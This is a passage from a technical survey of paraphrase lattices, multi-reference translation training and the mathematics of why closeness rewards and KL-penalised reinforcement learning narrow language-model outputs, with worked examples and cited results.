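Building lattices by hand takes several hours per sentence, which is impractical for large datasets. *Automated Paraphrase Lattice Creation for HyTER Machine Translation Evaluation* (Apidianaki, Wisniewski and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that generates them. The program looks up each content word of a reference in a large database of paraphrases, then scores each substitute by how similar its embedding is to those of the original word and the neighbouring words. The lattice contains every combination of the substitutes.

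One of their examples starts from "Matt Damon downplays diversity in filmmaking" and has 48 paths. One path is "Matt Damon underestimates richness in cinematography". Each substitution is defensible on its own, but together they produce a different claim.

Even so, the automatic lattices did nearly as well as handmade ones on Dreyer and Marcu's sentences. The table gives the median number of paths and the absolute sentence-level correlation with HTER. The handmade networks in this comparison had fewer paths than the fully merged ones described above.

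| Lattice | Paths, Arabic | Correlation, Arabic | Paths, Chinese | Correlation, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handmade | 9.5 million | 0.667 | 7.8 billion | 0.672 |
| Automatic, all substitutes | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 0.673 | 8.5 × 10²⁷ | 0.616 |
| Automatic, filtered | 10,803 | 0.671 | 3.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.605 |
| None (BLEU) | – | 0.563 | – | 0.556 |

For Arabic, a lattice with about 11,000 paths worked as well as one with 10²⁷, so the number of paths is a very poor predictor of how useful a lattice is.

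Results were middling on a larger, newer dataset from the 2016 WMT metrics competition. The automatic version of HyTER beat sentence-level BLEU for four of six source languages and placed between sixth and tenth among 15 metrics. Apidianaki and colleagues attributed this partly to noisier data and partly to better translation systems. The newer neural systems made fewer mistakes in word choice, which is mostly where a lattice of single-word substitutes helps, since it can't represent a restructured sentence.

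Another way to build a lattice automatically is to merge existing human-written references. Zheng, Ma and Huang (2018), in *Multi-Reference Training with Pseudo-References for Neural Translation and Text Generation*, start with three translations of a Chinese sentence about Indonesia's opposition to foreign troops. If two references share a word, the program can join them there, so that a new sentence can begin as one reference and continue as the other. Joining identical words gave 33 new sentences, such as "Indonesia repeats its opposition to foreign military presence".

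Joining sentences at a shared word goes wrong when the word has a different function in each. One caption for a photograph describes elephants "next to a brick building", and another describes elephants that "try to fit through a small entry". Joining them at "to" produces "Two elephants try to a small entry". Zheng and colleagues therefore used a language model to represent each word in its context and merged words whose representations were similar enough. This keeps the two uses of "to" separate and lets the program merge "troops" with "armies". With this method, the Indonesian example gave 213 new sentences.

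An older method of this kind extracted lattices from collections of similar news sentences. It could paraphrase only 59 of 484 test sentences because the rest matched no lattice, according to *Using Paraphrases for Parameter Tuning in Statistical Machine Translation* (Madnani, Ayan and colleagues, 2007).

### Training on many references

If scoring against many references is useful, training on them might be too. Madnani and colleagues tried this with a statistical translation system, tuning a few weights to maximise BLEU on sentences with reference translations. With two human references per sentence, the tuned system scored 30.4 BLEU on a separate test. Adding a machine paraphrase of each reference raised the score to 31.1, close to the 31.3 from four human references.

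Zheng and colleagues trained a neural network on their merged references, after first training it on a million Chinese–English pairs with one reference each. The second stage used 4,667 sentences with four references each. Training on the first of the four gave 34.5 BLEU, training on all four gave 35.2, and expanding them to 50 per sentence with paths from the lattice gave 36.0. The gains were larger for image captions, where references differ more because people describe different parts of the picture. One caption per image gave 26.7 BLEU, five gave 30.9, and 20, including lattice paths, gave 31.8.

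When a lattice had more paths than they needed, Zheng and colleagues kept those with the highest BLEU scores against the original references. This removes many bad merges, but also the paths that differ most from what the annotators wrote.

Khayrallah, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Simulated Multiple Reference Training Improves Low-Resource Machine Translation*, skip the lattice. They use a paraphrasing model, which takes the reference and assigns a probability to each possible next word of a paraphrase. During training, they sample a path through these choices, and at each step they train the translation model to match the paraphraser's whole distribution:

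loss = −Σ p_paraphraser(v) · log p_translator(v)

The sum runs over all words v in the vocabulary. Ordinary training replaces the paraphraser's distribution with one that gives the reference's next word a probability of 1. Suppose the reference is "The tortoise beat the hare" and the paraphraser gives "beat" 0.5, "defeated" 0.3 and "outran" 0.2. The loss is lowest when the translator gives the same three probabilities, which amount to an effective number of 2.63 words. Ordinary training on this sentence alone would push the probability of "beat" towards 1.

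Khayrallah and colleagues used this loss about half the time and the ordinary one otherwise. BLEU rose by 1.2 to 7.0 points on 12 small datasets of 8,000 to 47,000 sentence pairs. Some of the systems were very poor to begin with, including the Indonesian one, which had the largest gain, from 5.3 to 12.3. The gains shrank with more data. For Bengali, the gain was 3.7 points with 25,000 sentence pairs, 0.8 with 100,000, and a statistically insignificant 0.1 with 132,000. A large dataset probably already contains similar sentences translated in different ways, so paraphrasing adds less variety.

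Novels can have several human translations, because publishers commission new translations of the same book. Wu, Wieting and Smith (2026), in *Learning from Many Voices*, trained three models on French and Russian fiction, using either one human translation of each paragraph or all the available ones. For French, the extra translations raised BLEU from 41.4 to 44.3 for one model and from 33.5 to 35.2 for another, but lowered it from 28.8 to 26.8 for the third. For Russian, all three improved, by 1.0 to 2.4 points. Using all the translations also more than doubled the number of training pairs, though the number of source paragraphs stayed the same.

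Paraphrases by language models were a poor substitute for human translations. The best set of paraphrases slightly improved two of the three French models compared with a single human translation. For Russian, every set made every model worse, in one case lowering BLEU from 31.9 to 18.9. When professional translators compared French outputs, they preferred the model trained on human translations 50% of the time and the one trained with the best paraphrases 32% of the time.

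Wu and colleagues also grouped paragraphs by how similar their human translations were to each other. For French, one model reached 35.0 BLEU when trained on paragraphs with very similar translations, 34.7 with moderately similar ones, and only 19.5 with dissimilar ones. Some of the dissimilar translations were probably matched to the wrong paragraph, but in others the translators had read the text differently. Removing this group is sensible if the goal is a better average translation, but it also removes the examples from which a model could learn the most about different readings.

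Generated references can also reduce variety on purpose, since what a model learns from them depends on how they differ from the original reference. Live translation works best when the translation follows the word order of the source. *Improving Simultaneous Translation with Pseudo References* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) added references that follow this order, which improved BLEU by up to 2.8 points.

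All of these projects measured quality, mostly with BLEU. Zheng and colleagues and Khayrallah and colleagues didn't measure how varied their models' outputs were, and Wu and colleagues don't include diversity in their main results. *Massively Multilingual Text Translation For Low-Resource Languages* (2024), which treats different translations of a text as if they were separate languages, argues that paraphrases increase lexical diversity, but the argument is about making the most of scarce training data. Zheng and colleagues and Khayrallah and colleagues also used beam search, which looks for one highly probable translation, so a model that had learned ten good translations could produce the same output as a model that had learned one. Khayrallah and colleagues' loss should in theory spread probability over more wordings, but their experiments don't show whether it did.

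### Where people list answers today

Lists of acceptable answers suit language teaching, where software has to grade the different answers learners give to the same question. Duolingo, a language-learning app, released a dataset with an average of about 300 accepted translations per English sentence, according to *Machine Translation Robustness to Natural Asemantic Variation* (2022). The dataset also records how often learners used each translation, which a plain lattice doesn't. *Simultaneous paraphrasing and translation by fine-tuning Transformer models* (2020) describes the lists as handcrafted and field-tested. Field testing gives Duolingo a chance to add correct answers that learners submit but that aren't yet on the list.

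Speech recognition is a more recent example. There is usually only one right answer to what someone said, but often several ways to write it. *asr_eval* (Sedukhin and Kostin, 2026) lets annotators write "{Fourth|4th}" for alternatives, put optional words in braces, and use a wildcard for speech too unclear to transcribe. Its program fills in a table with a row for each word of the annotation and a column for each word of the output. It can skip alternatives it doesn't use and, like HyTER, never lists the paths.

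Sedukhin and Kostin then trained a speech recognition model, Whisper, on a Russian dataset and tested it on 500 recordings from the same source. The medium-sized version's word error rate appeared to improve by about 3 percentage points when scored against the original transcripts, which give one answer each, but it didn't improve when scored against new transcripts that allowed alternatives. The model had apparently learned the annotators' habits, such as how they spelled a common swear word. Standardising numbers and removing filler words before scoring didn't remove the false improvement. This is direct evidence that scoring against one reference can reward a model for copying arbitrary choices.

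They also found missing alternatives by running several speech models on the same recordings and checking where the models' output differed from the annotation. Some of the differing outputs were valid transcriptions that the annotator hadn't thought of.

Developers increasingly ask language models to write answer keys, and these have the same weakness as the handmade networks. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models were asked either to list all the words that fit or to judge the words one at a time. They were scored on F1, which combines the share of fitting words that the model found with the share of its chosen words that fit. The largest open model they tested, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 0.48 for listing and 0.77 for judging. Smaller models from the same family scored at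 least 0.98 when they wrote the rule as a short program and a computer applied it.

Newer models can solve this task. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.1 scored 0.98 for both listing and judging, probably because it could check the words one by one before answering. But this works because the task has a rule and a short list of candidates. Chen, Chen and colleagues also tested a task that has neither, asking models for every word with a given meaning. Qwen2.5-72B found 58% of the synonyms in the WordNet dictionary. They didn't repeat this test with reasoning turned on.

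Omissions are also hard to find afterwards. A reviewer can check each item on a list, but has to think of a missing one to notice it. When Chen, Chen and colleagues put wrong words into lists of synonyms, two smaller Qwen models caught 71% and 86% of them. When the researchers removed correct words instead, the same models restored only 10% and 15%. The 72B model restored 38%, but it also added more than five words per list to lists that were already complete according to WordNet. Some of those additions may have been real synonyms that WordNet lacks.

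Incomplete keys harm training when developers use them as rewards. On a task with exact answers, training with a model-written key that had 93% of them lowered accuracy by 1.9 points compared with a complete key. On the synonym task, the drop was 18.5 points as measured against WordNet, which is itself incomplete.

### Why advice doesn't fit in a lattice

Lattices work best when something outside the answer, such as a source sentence or a recording, determines what the answer should mean, and when the writer's choices are mostly independent. The choices are independent in the phrase about Berlusconi, where "premier" and "PM" both work whether or not the first name appears. Short translations, transcripts, names, dates and units are good candidates.

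Advice usually fails on both counts. The question "My flatmate never washes up. What should I do?" doesn't determine which actions an answer should recommend, so annotators would have to think of every reasonable action as well as every way to phrase it. The choices also depend on each other. Joining the answers "Propose a rota, and put it on the fridge" and "Buy your own plates, and keep them in your room" at "and" gives the nonsensical "Propose a rota, and keep them in your room". Annotators could prevent this by keeping the two answers on separate paths, but if they do that throughout, the lattice becomes a list of whole answers and no longer saves any work.

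Essays and stories have the same problem over longer stretches of text. The first paragraph of an essay commits the writer to a position, and every later paragraph has to fit it. At HyTER's pace of 2 to 2.5 hours for 24 words, a 300-word answer would also take one annotator 25 to 31 hours, even if its sentences were as independent as those in the test set.

A list of acceptable recommendations for the flatmate would be much shorter than a list of acceptable answers, because it wouldn't need to cover wording. But someone would still have to decide whether an answer makes one of those recommendations, and what to do with a sensible recommendation that nobody had listed. The same problem arises with rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer should contain. The instructions for writing them in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) include a warning that the reference answer is "not necessarily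 exhaustive".

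## Why would rewarding closeness to one reference narrow the outputs?

Developers can use a reference for supervised fine-tuning or in a closeness reward for reinforcement learning. Both push the model towards the same text, but the best policy under supervised fine-tuning is to vary answers as much as the people who wrote the references did, while the best policy under a closeness reward is usually to give the same answer every time.

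### The same references under two objectives

Suppose many prompts ask, in slightly different words, what to do about a flatmate who never washes up. Each prompt has one reference answer, written by one of many sensible advisers. The advice is to set up a rota (A) in half of the references, to raise the matter over dinner (B) in 30%, and to use separate plates (C) in 20%. Nothing in a prompt indicates which advice its reference contains. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat all answers that recommend the same action as one answer.

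SFT minimises the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the reference. If the references have probabilities p and the model gives the answers probabilities q, the average loss is

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model. The second is the KL divergence from the references to the model, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The best policy therefore gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Statisticians call a score strictly proper if only the true probabilities achieve the best average. Shao, Meng and colleagues explain in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) that the log score is the only strictly proper score that depends solely on the model's probability for the observed answer. One reference per prompt is therefore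 enough to compute it, and the variety comes from the other prompts. A model that always proposed a rota would score very well on half of the prompts and have an infinite loss on the rest.

This result describes the average over an unlimited supply of prompts. With a finite set, a large model can memorise which reference belongs to which prompt.

Now suppose that the model writes an answer and earns 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. Over many prompts, A earns 0.5 on average, B earns 0.3 and C earns 0.2, so a policy earns

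0.5 · q(A) + 0.3 · q(B) + 0.2 · q(C)

This is a weighted average of three fixed numbers, and it can't exceed the largest of them. Always saying A reaches that maximum.

| Probabilities of A, B, C | Average log loss (lower is better) | Average reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| One third each | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.55 | 0.475 |
| 1, 0, 0 | Infinite | 0.50 |

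The two columns differ because the expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities. Moving one percentage point of probability from C to A always raises the expected reward by the same amount, no matter how rare C already is. Under the log loss, each further point taken from C adds more to the loss than the one before.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that better exploration or a better reward wouldn't stop the outputs from narrowing. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, the policy with the highest average reward would put all its probability on the top-scoring answer, or on the top few if they tied. They concede that someone who wants a translation or a summary may only care about the best one, but a full distribution is still useful because it shows how uncertain the model is.

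A small change to the reward would make it strictly proper. The Brier score, which Shao and colleagues used to train translation and chat models, equals 2q(y) − Σ q² when the reference is y. Its average is twice the average exact-match reward minus the collision probability, so it penalises a policy for repeating itself. Matching the advisers now scores 2 × 0.38 − 0.38 = 0.38, while always saying A scores 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0. The narrowing therefore comes from maximising average closeness without a penalty for repetition, not from having only one reference per prompt.

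### Partial credit and the bland middle

With exact matching, the highest-scoring answer is at least one that many people gave. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) notes that choosing the answer with the highest expected match amounts to majority voting. Most closeness rewards also give partial credit, so the highest-scoring answer can be one that nobody wrote.

Consider a fourth answer, M: "Talk to them and find an arrangement that suits you both." It overlaps with all three pieces of advice and commits to none. Suppose a similarity score gives 0.2 to any two of A, B and C, and 0.7 to M paired with any of them. The expected rewards are then

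- A: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60
- B: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44
- C: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36
- M: 0.70

M wins although it appears in none of the references. These similarities are invented, and A would win if M scored only 0.5, but the problem also arises in practice. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) studies prompts that allow replies of different kinds, such as a list or a paragraph, or replies with different emotions. It warns that choosing by average similarity may select an output that represents the whole range fairly well but isn't the best example of any one kind.

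The references can also be the model's own samples. In *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2026) trained models for translation and summarisation by sampling a group of answers to each prompt and rewarding each answer by its average similarity to the group, with no KL penalty. If the similarity score were exact matching, the average reward would be the collision probability, the chance that two sampled answers are the same, and training would maximise it directly. A policy that initially gave answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would start with an average reward of 0.38 and reach 1 by always giving A.

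Ichihara and colleagues had a good reason for this choice. An existing method is slow because it generates many candidates for each request and returns the one most similar to the rest. Their trained models often matched or beat it with a single generation. The narrowing may not matter to a user who wants one dependable translation.

### What a KL penalty changes

Most preference tuning includes a KL penalty. Write s for the starting policy's probabilities and r for the reward. The objective is

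Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log(q(y)/s(y))

To find the best policy, move the reward inside the logarithm:

−β Σ q(y) log( q(y) / [s(y) · exp(r(y)/β)] )

The terms in square brackets don't add up to one, so divide them by their sum Z to get a probability distribution:

q*(y) = s(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence from q to q*. The first term is fixed, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when q equals q*, so q* is the unique optimum. Under q*, each answer's probability is its starting probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

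In the example, suppose SFT has worked perfectly, so the starting policy gives the answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With exact-match rewards of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and β = 0.1, the values of exp(reward/β) are 148.4, 20.1 and 7.4. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives 74.2, 6.0 and 1.5, which rescale to about 91%, 7% and 2%. The effective number of answers falls from 2.63 to 1.20.

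| β | A | B | C | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward (starting policy) | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.63 |
| 1 | 56% | 27% | 17% | 2.40 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 7% | 2% | 1.20 |
| 0.05 | 98.8% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 1.02 |
| No penalty (β = 0) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

The value of β means little unless you know the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by ten.

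Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, with the starting policy as the prior belief, exp(reward/β) as the evidence, and the optimum as the updated belief. All three pieces of advice are acceptable, yet at β = 0.1 a closeness reward counts as evidence 7.4 times as strong for A as for B, only because more advisers happened to write A. The starting policy has already learned how common A is, so the reward counts A's popularity a second time.

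Some work describes the penalty as a safeguard against this. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL-regularised policy can't collapse, in the sense that every answer with some starting probability keeps some probability. This is true, but the remaining probability can be tiny. At β = 0.01, C would keep a probability of about 4 in 100 trillion.

### Reward gaps and starting biases

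Dividing one answer's probability by another's removes Z from the formula:

q*(y₁) / q*(y₂) = s(y₁)/s(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

For A and B at β = 0.1, this ratio is 0.5/0.3 × exp(2) = 12.3. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses the ratio to explain why diversity falls in reinforcement learning. It argues that the policy that maximises the objective is often less diverse, so perfect optimisation and unlimited computing power wouldn't prevent the fall.

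Their first point is that a small difference in reward can produce an enormous difference in probability, because relative probabilities depend on the exponential of the reward gap divided by β. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a gap of 0.1 makes the better-scoring of two answers that started out equally likely more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. Gaps of that size are easy to find among good answers. Averaged BLEU, for example, scored "it is raining heavily" 0.1 higher than "it is bucketing down", though both are correct. That gap multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 2.7 at β = 0.1 and by 22,000 at β = 0.01.

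If every acceptable answer earns a reward of 1, the exponentials cancel and A, B and C stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for any positive β. Such a reward can still improve the model by making wrong answers less likely. Suppose the starting policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16, and gives a wrong answer the remaining 0.20. With β = 0.1 and a reward of 0 for the wrong answer, its probability falls to about 0.001%, and the other three rise to about 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, keeping their original proportions.

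A complete paraphrase lattice would provide this kind of reward. But omissions matter far more here than they do in evaluation. If the list contains A and B but not C, and C earns 0, C's optimal probability at β = 0.1 drops from 20% to about 1 in 88,000. Partial credit reduces the penalty for a near miss. "It is tipping down", the translation missing from the earlier lattice, would lose 0.25 of reward, and its odds relative to a listed answer would fall by a factor of 12.

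GX-Chen and colleagues also point out that equal rewards preserve whatever bias the starting policy had. If the starting policy gives one correct answer 15 times the probability of another, the optimal policy does too, and lowering β doesn't change that ratio. If the flatmate model had started at 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, it would have stayed there. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want all high-reward answers to have high probability. But the objective only fails to widen the policy here, whereas it narrows the policy when rewards are unequal.

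When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, β decides which answer comes out ahead. The two are equally probable when

β = reward gap / log of the ratio of starting probabilities

Suppose the flatmate model starts with 5% on the bland answer M and 47.5% on A. M's reward is higher by 0.1, and the log of the ratio of A's starting probability to M's is 2.25, so the two answers become equally probable at β = 0.1/2.25 = 0.044. Above that value A remains more probable, and below it the policy mostly tells people to find an arrangement that suits them both. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the formula in a simulation where one answer started out more probable and another earned a higher reward. The formula predicted that the second answer would become more probable at β = 0.132, and in the simulation the switch occurred somewhere between 0.15 and 0.10.

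### Forward KL is no automatic cure

The penalty described so far is a reverse KL divergence because it averages over the policy's own answers. A forward KL divergence averages over the other distribution's answers. SFT minimises a forward KL divergence from the references to the policy, which is why its loss rises so much when the policy drops an answer. An obvious fix is to keep the reward and make the penalty a forward KL divergence from the starting policy.

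GX-Chen and colleagues show that this gives a different optimum:

q*(y) = β · s(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Here Λ is a number slightly above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. In the example with β = 0.1, Λ is 0.560 and the probabilities are 82.9%, 11.5% and 5.6%. The effective number is 1.42, compared with 1.20 for the usual penalty, so this preserves more variety, but most of it is still lost. With equal rewards, the denominators are all the same, so the starting proportions don't change, including any biases in them.

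The forward and reverse penalties differ more at small β. With β = 0.01, the forward penalty leaves B with a probability of 1.5%, whereas the reverse penalty leaves it with about one in a billion. As β decreases, the probability of a lower-scoring answer shrinks roughly in proportion to β under a forward penalty and exponentially under a reverse one.

This may help reconcile the theory with more encouraging experiments. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual penalty with others that keep referring back to the starting policy's answers. On mathematics problems and database queries, this improved both the accuracy of single answers and the chance that at least one of several samples was correct. The choice of penalty can matter a good deal in practice, but choosing a different penalty doesn't guarantee that every good answer stays in use.

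A flexible enough model can match a target distribution with two peaks by minimising either forward or reverse KL, so what matters is whether the target has two peaks. The intuition that forward KL covers everything comes partly from models that are too simple to fit their target. For example, a single bell curve can't fit two peaks, so minimising forward KL stretches it over both, while minimising reverse KL settles it on one. The intuition also doesn't carry over to adding a forward KL penalty to a reward, which GX-Chen and colleagues prove isn't the same as minimising forward KL to some fixed target.

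### Collapse when all good answers earn the same

The formulas describe the best policy, but training may stop before reaching it or settle on a different one. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, on ordinary user requests with a learned reward model. Two standard reinforcement learning methods raised the reward from 10.9 to about 15, evidently without collapsing the policy to one answer. The average number of distinct answers fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one method and 3.88 with the other, both well within the margin of error. Embedding diversity fell somewhat more clearly, from 0.22 to 0.19.

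In another of their experiments, the outputs narrowed more than the formula predicts. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a slightly larger model, for a random number that was either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either. With equal rewards, the optimum should have kept the starting model's proportions. But across a range of values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the numbers. Most of these settled on 1, which the starting model favoured. The rest settled on 2, so the starting bias can't fully explain the narrowing.

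Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer another one, based on how the policy moves during training. They consider a simple model with one adjustable score per answer. If gradient ascent raises the average reward, the ratio of two answers' probabilities changes at the rate

d/dt log(qᵢ/qⱼ) = qᵢaᵢ − qⱼaⱼ

where aᵢ is answer i's reward minus the current average. An answer that is already common comes up more often in the samples, so it gets a larger push even if its reward is no higher.

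If the policy gives acceptable answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16, and one wrong answer 0.20, the average reward is 0.8. Each acceptable answer is then 0.2 above average, and A pulls away from B at a rate of 0.2 × (0.40 − 0.24) = 0.032. By the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, the shares of the acceptable probability held by A, B and C have moved from 50%, 30% and 20% to about 69%, 20% and 11%. When it reaches 0.1%, they are about 85%, 10% and 5%. The drift slows as the wrong answer disappears, because the reward for each acceptable answer is then barely above average.

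Sinha and colleagues go too far when they call the collapse inevitable and say that a KL penalty only softens it. If no answer is wrong, every answer earns exactly the average reward and the equation gives no drift. A penalty also pulls the answers back towards their starting proportions, an effect the equation leaves out, and when rewards are equal, the optimum with a penalty keeps those proportions. But the pull is weak when β is small, which fits the runs that produced only one number.

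In one experiment, an agent moved through a grid towards two goals with equal rewards. One goal could be reached by 35 paths and the other by 7. The agent found both goals early in standard training, but by the end nearly all its attempts went to the one with 35 paths. Language may have a similar bias towards advice that people can phrase in many ways, since each phrasing is another path to the same recommendation.

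*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyses rewards of 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one, which are common in training on mathematics and code. Without a penalty, every policy that gives only valid answers earns 1, whether it uses all of them or just one, so the objective doesn't favour keeping more than one. With a penalty, the optimal policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model as β shrinks. The filtered model is the starting policy with the invalid answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled, like the return to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 above.

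In principle, this doesn't require a tiny β. To make 90% of the optimal policy's answers valid, β = 0.45 is enough if half of the starting policy's answers are valid, and β = 0.23 is enough if only a tenth are. But a language model may be unable to represent the filtered model. Because it writes one token at a time, filtering exactly would mean adjusting each token's probability for how likely its continuations are to end in a valid answer. Memorising one valid answer is much easier. When β is small, a slight advantage in validity outweighs a large loss of variety, so training can favour a narrow policy that is almost always valid over a broad one that makes some mistakes.

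Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last symbols are the same, which makes 9 of the 27 sequences valid. The policy being trained chooses the last symbol based only on the middle one, so it can't directly match the last symbol to the first. It can still produce a valid sequence every time by repeating one symbol throughout. At β = 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model gives about 49% to the six valid sequences that don't repeat one symbol throughout, while the trained policy gave them at most about 3% at either β.

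The model's limits explain the loss of those six sequences better than the loss of 111 and 222. A policy that spread its probability over all three repeated sequences would also be valid every time, and it would incur a smaller penalty because it stays closer to the starting policy. The last step of the collapse must therefore come from the path that training took. Dymetman found a similar effect with a model that could represent the filtered distribution exactly. The model still collapsed when training began with a very small β, but much less when training began from a policy already optimised at a moderate β.

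Dymetman suggests measuring the forward KL divergence from the filtered model to the policy, which rewards covering all the valid answers. In the three-symbol example, the best policy by this measure keeps far more of the valid sequences in use, but only 39% of its outputs are valid, compared with 35% for the starting policy. A model that can't represent the ideal distribution has to give up either some of its good answers or much of its accuracy.

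## What happened when models were trained towards references?

Researchers used closeness rewards in machine translation and image captioning for years before trying them on chat models. This early work used models that were tiny by current standards, but it is still useful because the training had no KL penalty. It therefore corresponds to the β = 0 row of the earlier table, where the best policy gives the same answer every time.

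### BLEU rewards in translation

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German-to-English system with REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning methods. The system first learned from reference translations in the ordinary way. It then sampled tokens of its own, and each update raised the probability of the sampled token in proportion to its reward:

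change in parameters ∝ r(y) · ∇ log p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability of the sampled token y, and ∇ log p(y) is the direction of parameter change that raises log p(y) fastest. To compute the reward r(y), the researchers sampled completions of the sentence after that token and averaged their BLEU scores against the reference.

BLEU on a separate test rose only slightly, from 30.31 to 30.73, but the system's next-token probabilities became much more concentrated. Their average entropy, which is higher when they are more evenly spread, fell from 3.45 to 2.82. If these figures use natural logarithms, that is like going from about 31 equally likely tokens to 17.

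Choshen and colleagues then gave every token a reward of 1, regardless of quality. BLEU rose to 30.72, almost the same gain as before. A constant reward contains no information about the reference, but it can still sharpen a policy. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 50%. Whichever one the system samples first rises above 50%, which makes it more likely to be sampled and reinforced again. If one token starts out more probable, it usually comes to dominate. Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect and suspect that it caused part of the gain in BLEU.

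A simulation showed how strong the effect can be, using a single choice among 30,715 tokens with starting probabilities from a real translation system. The reward was 2 for the best token, 1 for the other tokens that had started in the top ten, and 0 for the rest. Within 100,000 steps, REINFORCE made the best token the most probable one only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly moved in a million steps, because the policy almost never sampled it. The entropy fell from 3 to about 0.001, so the policy nearly always chose the same token, which was the wrong one unless the best token had started near the top.

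In the real system, when the reference's next token wasn't the top choice, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time. A closeness reward can therefore teach a model a good wording it rarely uses, but only if the model samples that wording during training. Otherwise, training mostly strengthens the choices the starting policy already made.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) disputed this explanation of the BLEU gains in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They trained German-to-English systems on the IWSLT14 dataset in two settings. In one, the system had already learned from IWSLT14, and in the other it had learned from a different dataset, so IWSLT14 was a new domain. The table shows how much the average probability of the most likely next token increased, along with BLEU on IWSLT14 test sentences.

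| Training | Top token, familiar domain | BLEU | Top token, new domain | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting system) | – | 34.12 | – | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | +25% | 34.24 | +89% | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus its running average | +28% | 34.40 | +95% | 24.53 |
| BLEU reward, sampling at temperature 1.2 | +17% | 34.15 | +79% | 21.58 |
| Constant reward | +1% | 34.13 | +115% | 20.35 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | – | +25% | 29.38 |

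In the new domain, the constant reward sharpened the system more than any other method but never improved on the starting system. Rescaling the BLEU rewards so that poor translations got negative ones added almost 1 BLEU point without extra sharpening. The reward's content therefore matters when the system has something new to learn. In the familiar domain, no method gained much more than half a BLEU point, which may be why a constant reward had looked as good as a real one. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that low-ranked reference tokens could move up, especially with a higher sampling temperature or with the average reward subtracted.

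The two papers still conflict on whether subtracting a baseline from the rewards helps. Learning stopped altogether when Choshen and colleagues subtracted a constant so that the rewards averaged zero, while Kiegeland and Kreutzer found that subtracting a running average helped in both settings. The papers disagree about what caused the gains in BLEU, but their results agree on sharpening. Every run with a BLEU reward made the top token more probable, by 17% to 33% in the familiar domain and 79% to 104% in the new one.

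Supervised fine-tuning in the new domain raised BLEU by 9 points and the top token's probability by 25%, while the plain BLEU reward raised BLEU by 2.3 points and the top token's probability by 89%. Some sharpening is healthy, because a model that has learned the right word should give it a higher probability. Neither team sampled several translations of the same sentence to measure how much variety was left, but researchers working on image captions ran a similar test.

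### CIDEr rewards in image captioning

Captions are closer to open-ended answers than translations are, because people describing the same picture mention different things. The COCO dataset has five human captions for each image. The usual score, CIDEr, represents a caption by its n-grams of one to four words and gives less weight to those that occur in the captions of many images. It then averages the caption's cosine similarity to each reference, so a caption scores higher if it uses wording that many of them share.

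Reinforcement learning on CIDEr became popular after Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, found a simple way to make it stable. For each training image, the model writes one caption by sampling and another by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable word at every step. The weight of the update is

CIDEr(sampled caption) − CIDEr(greedy caption)

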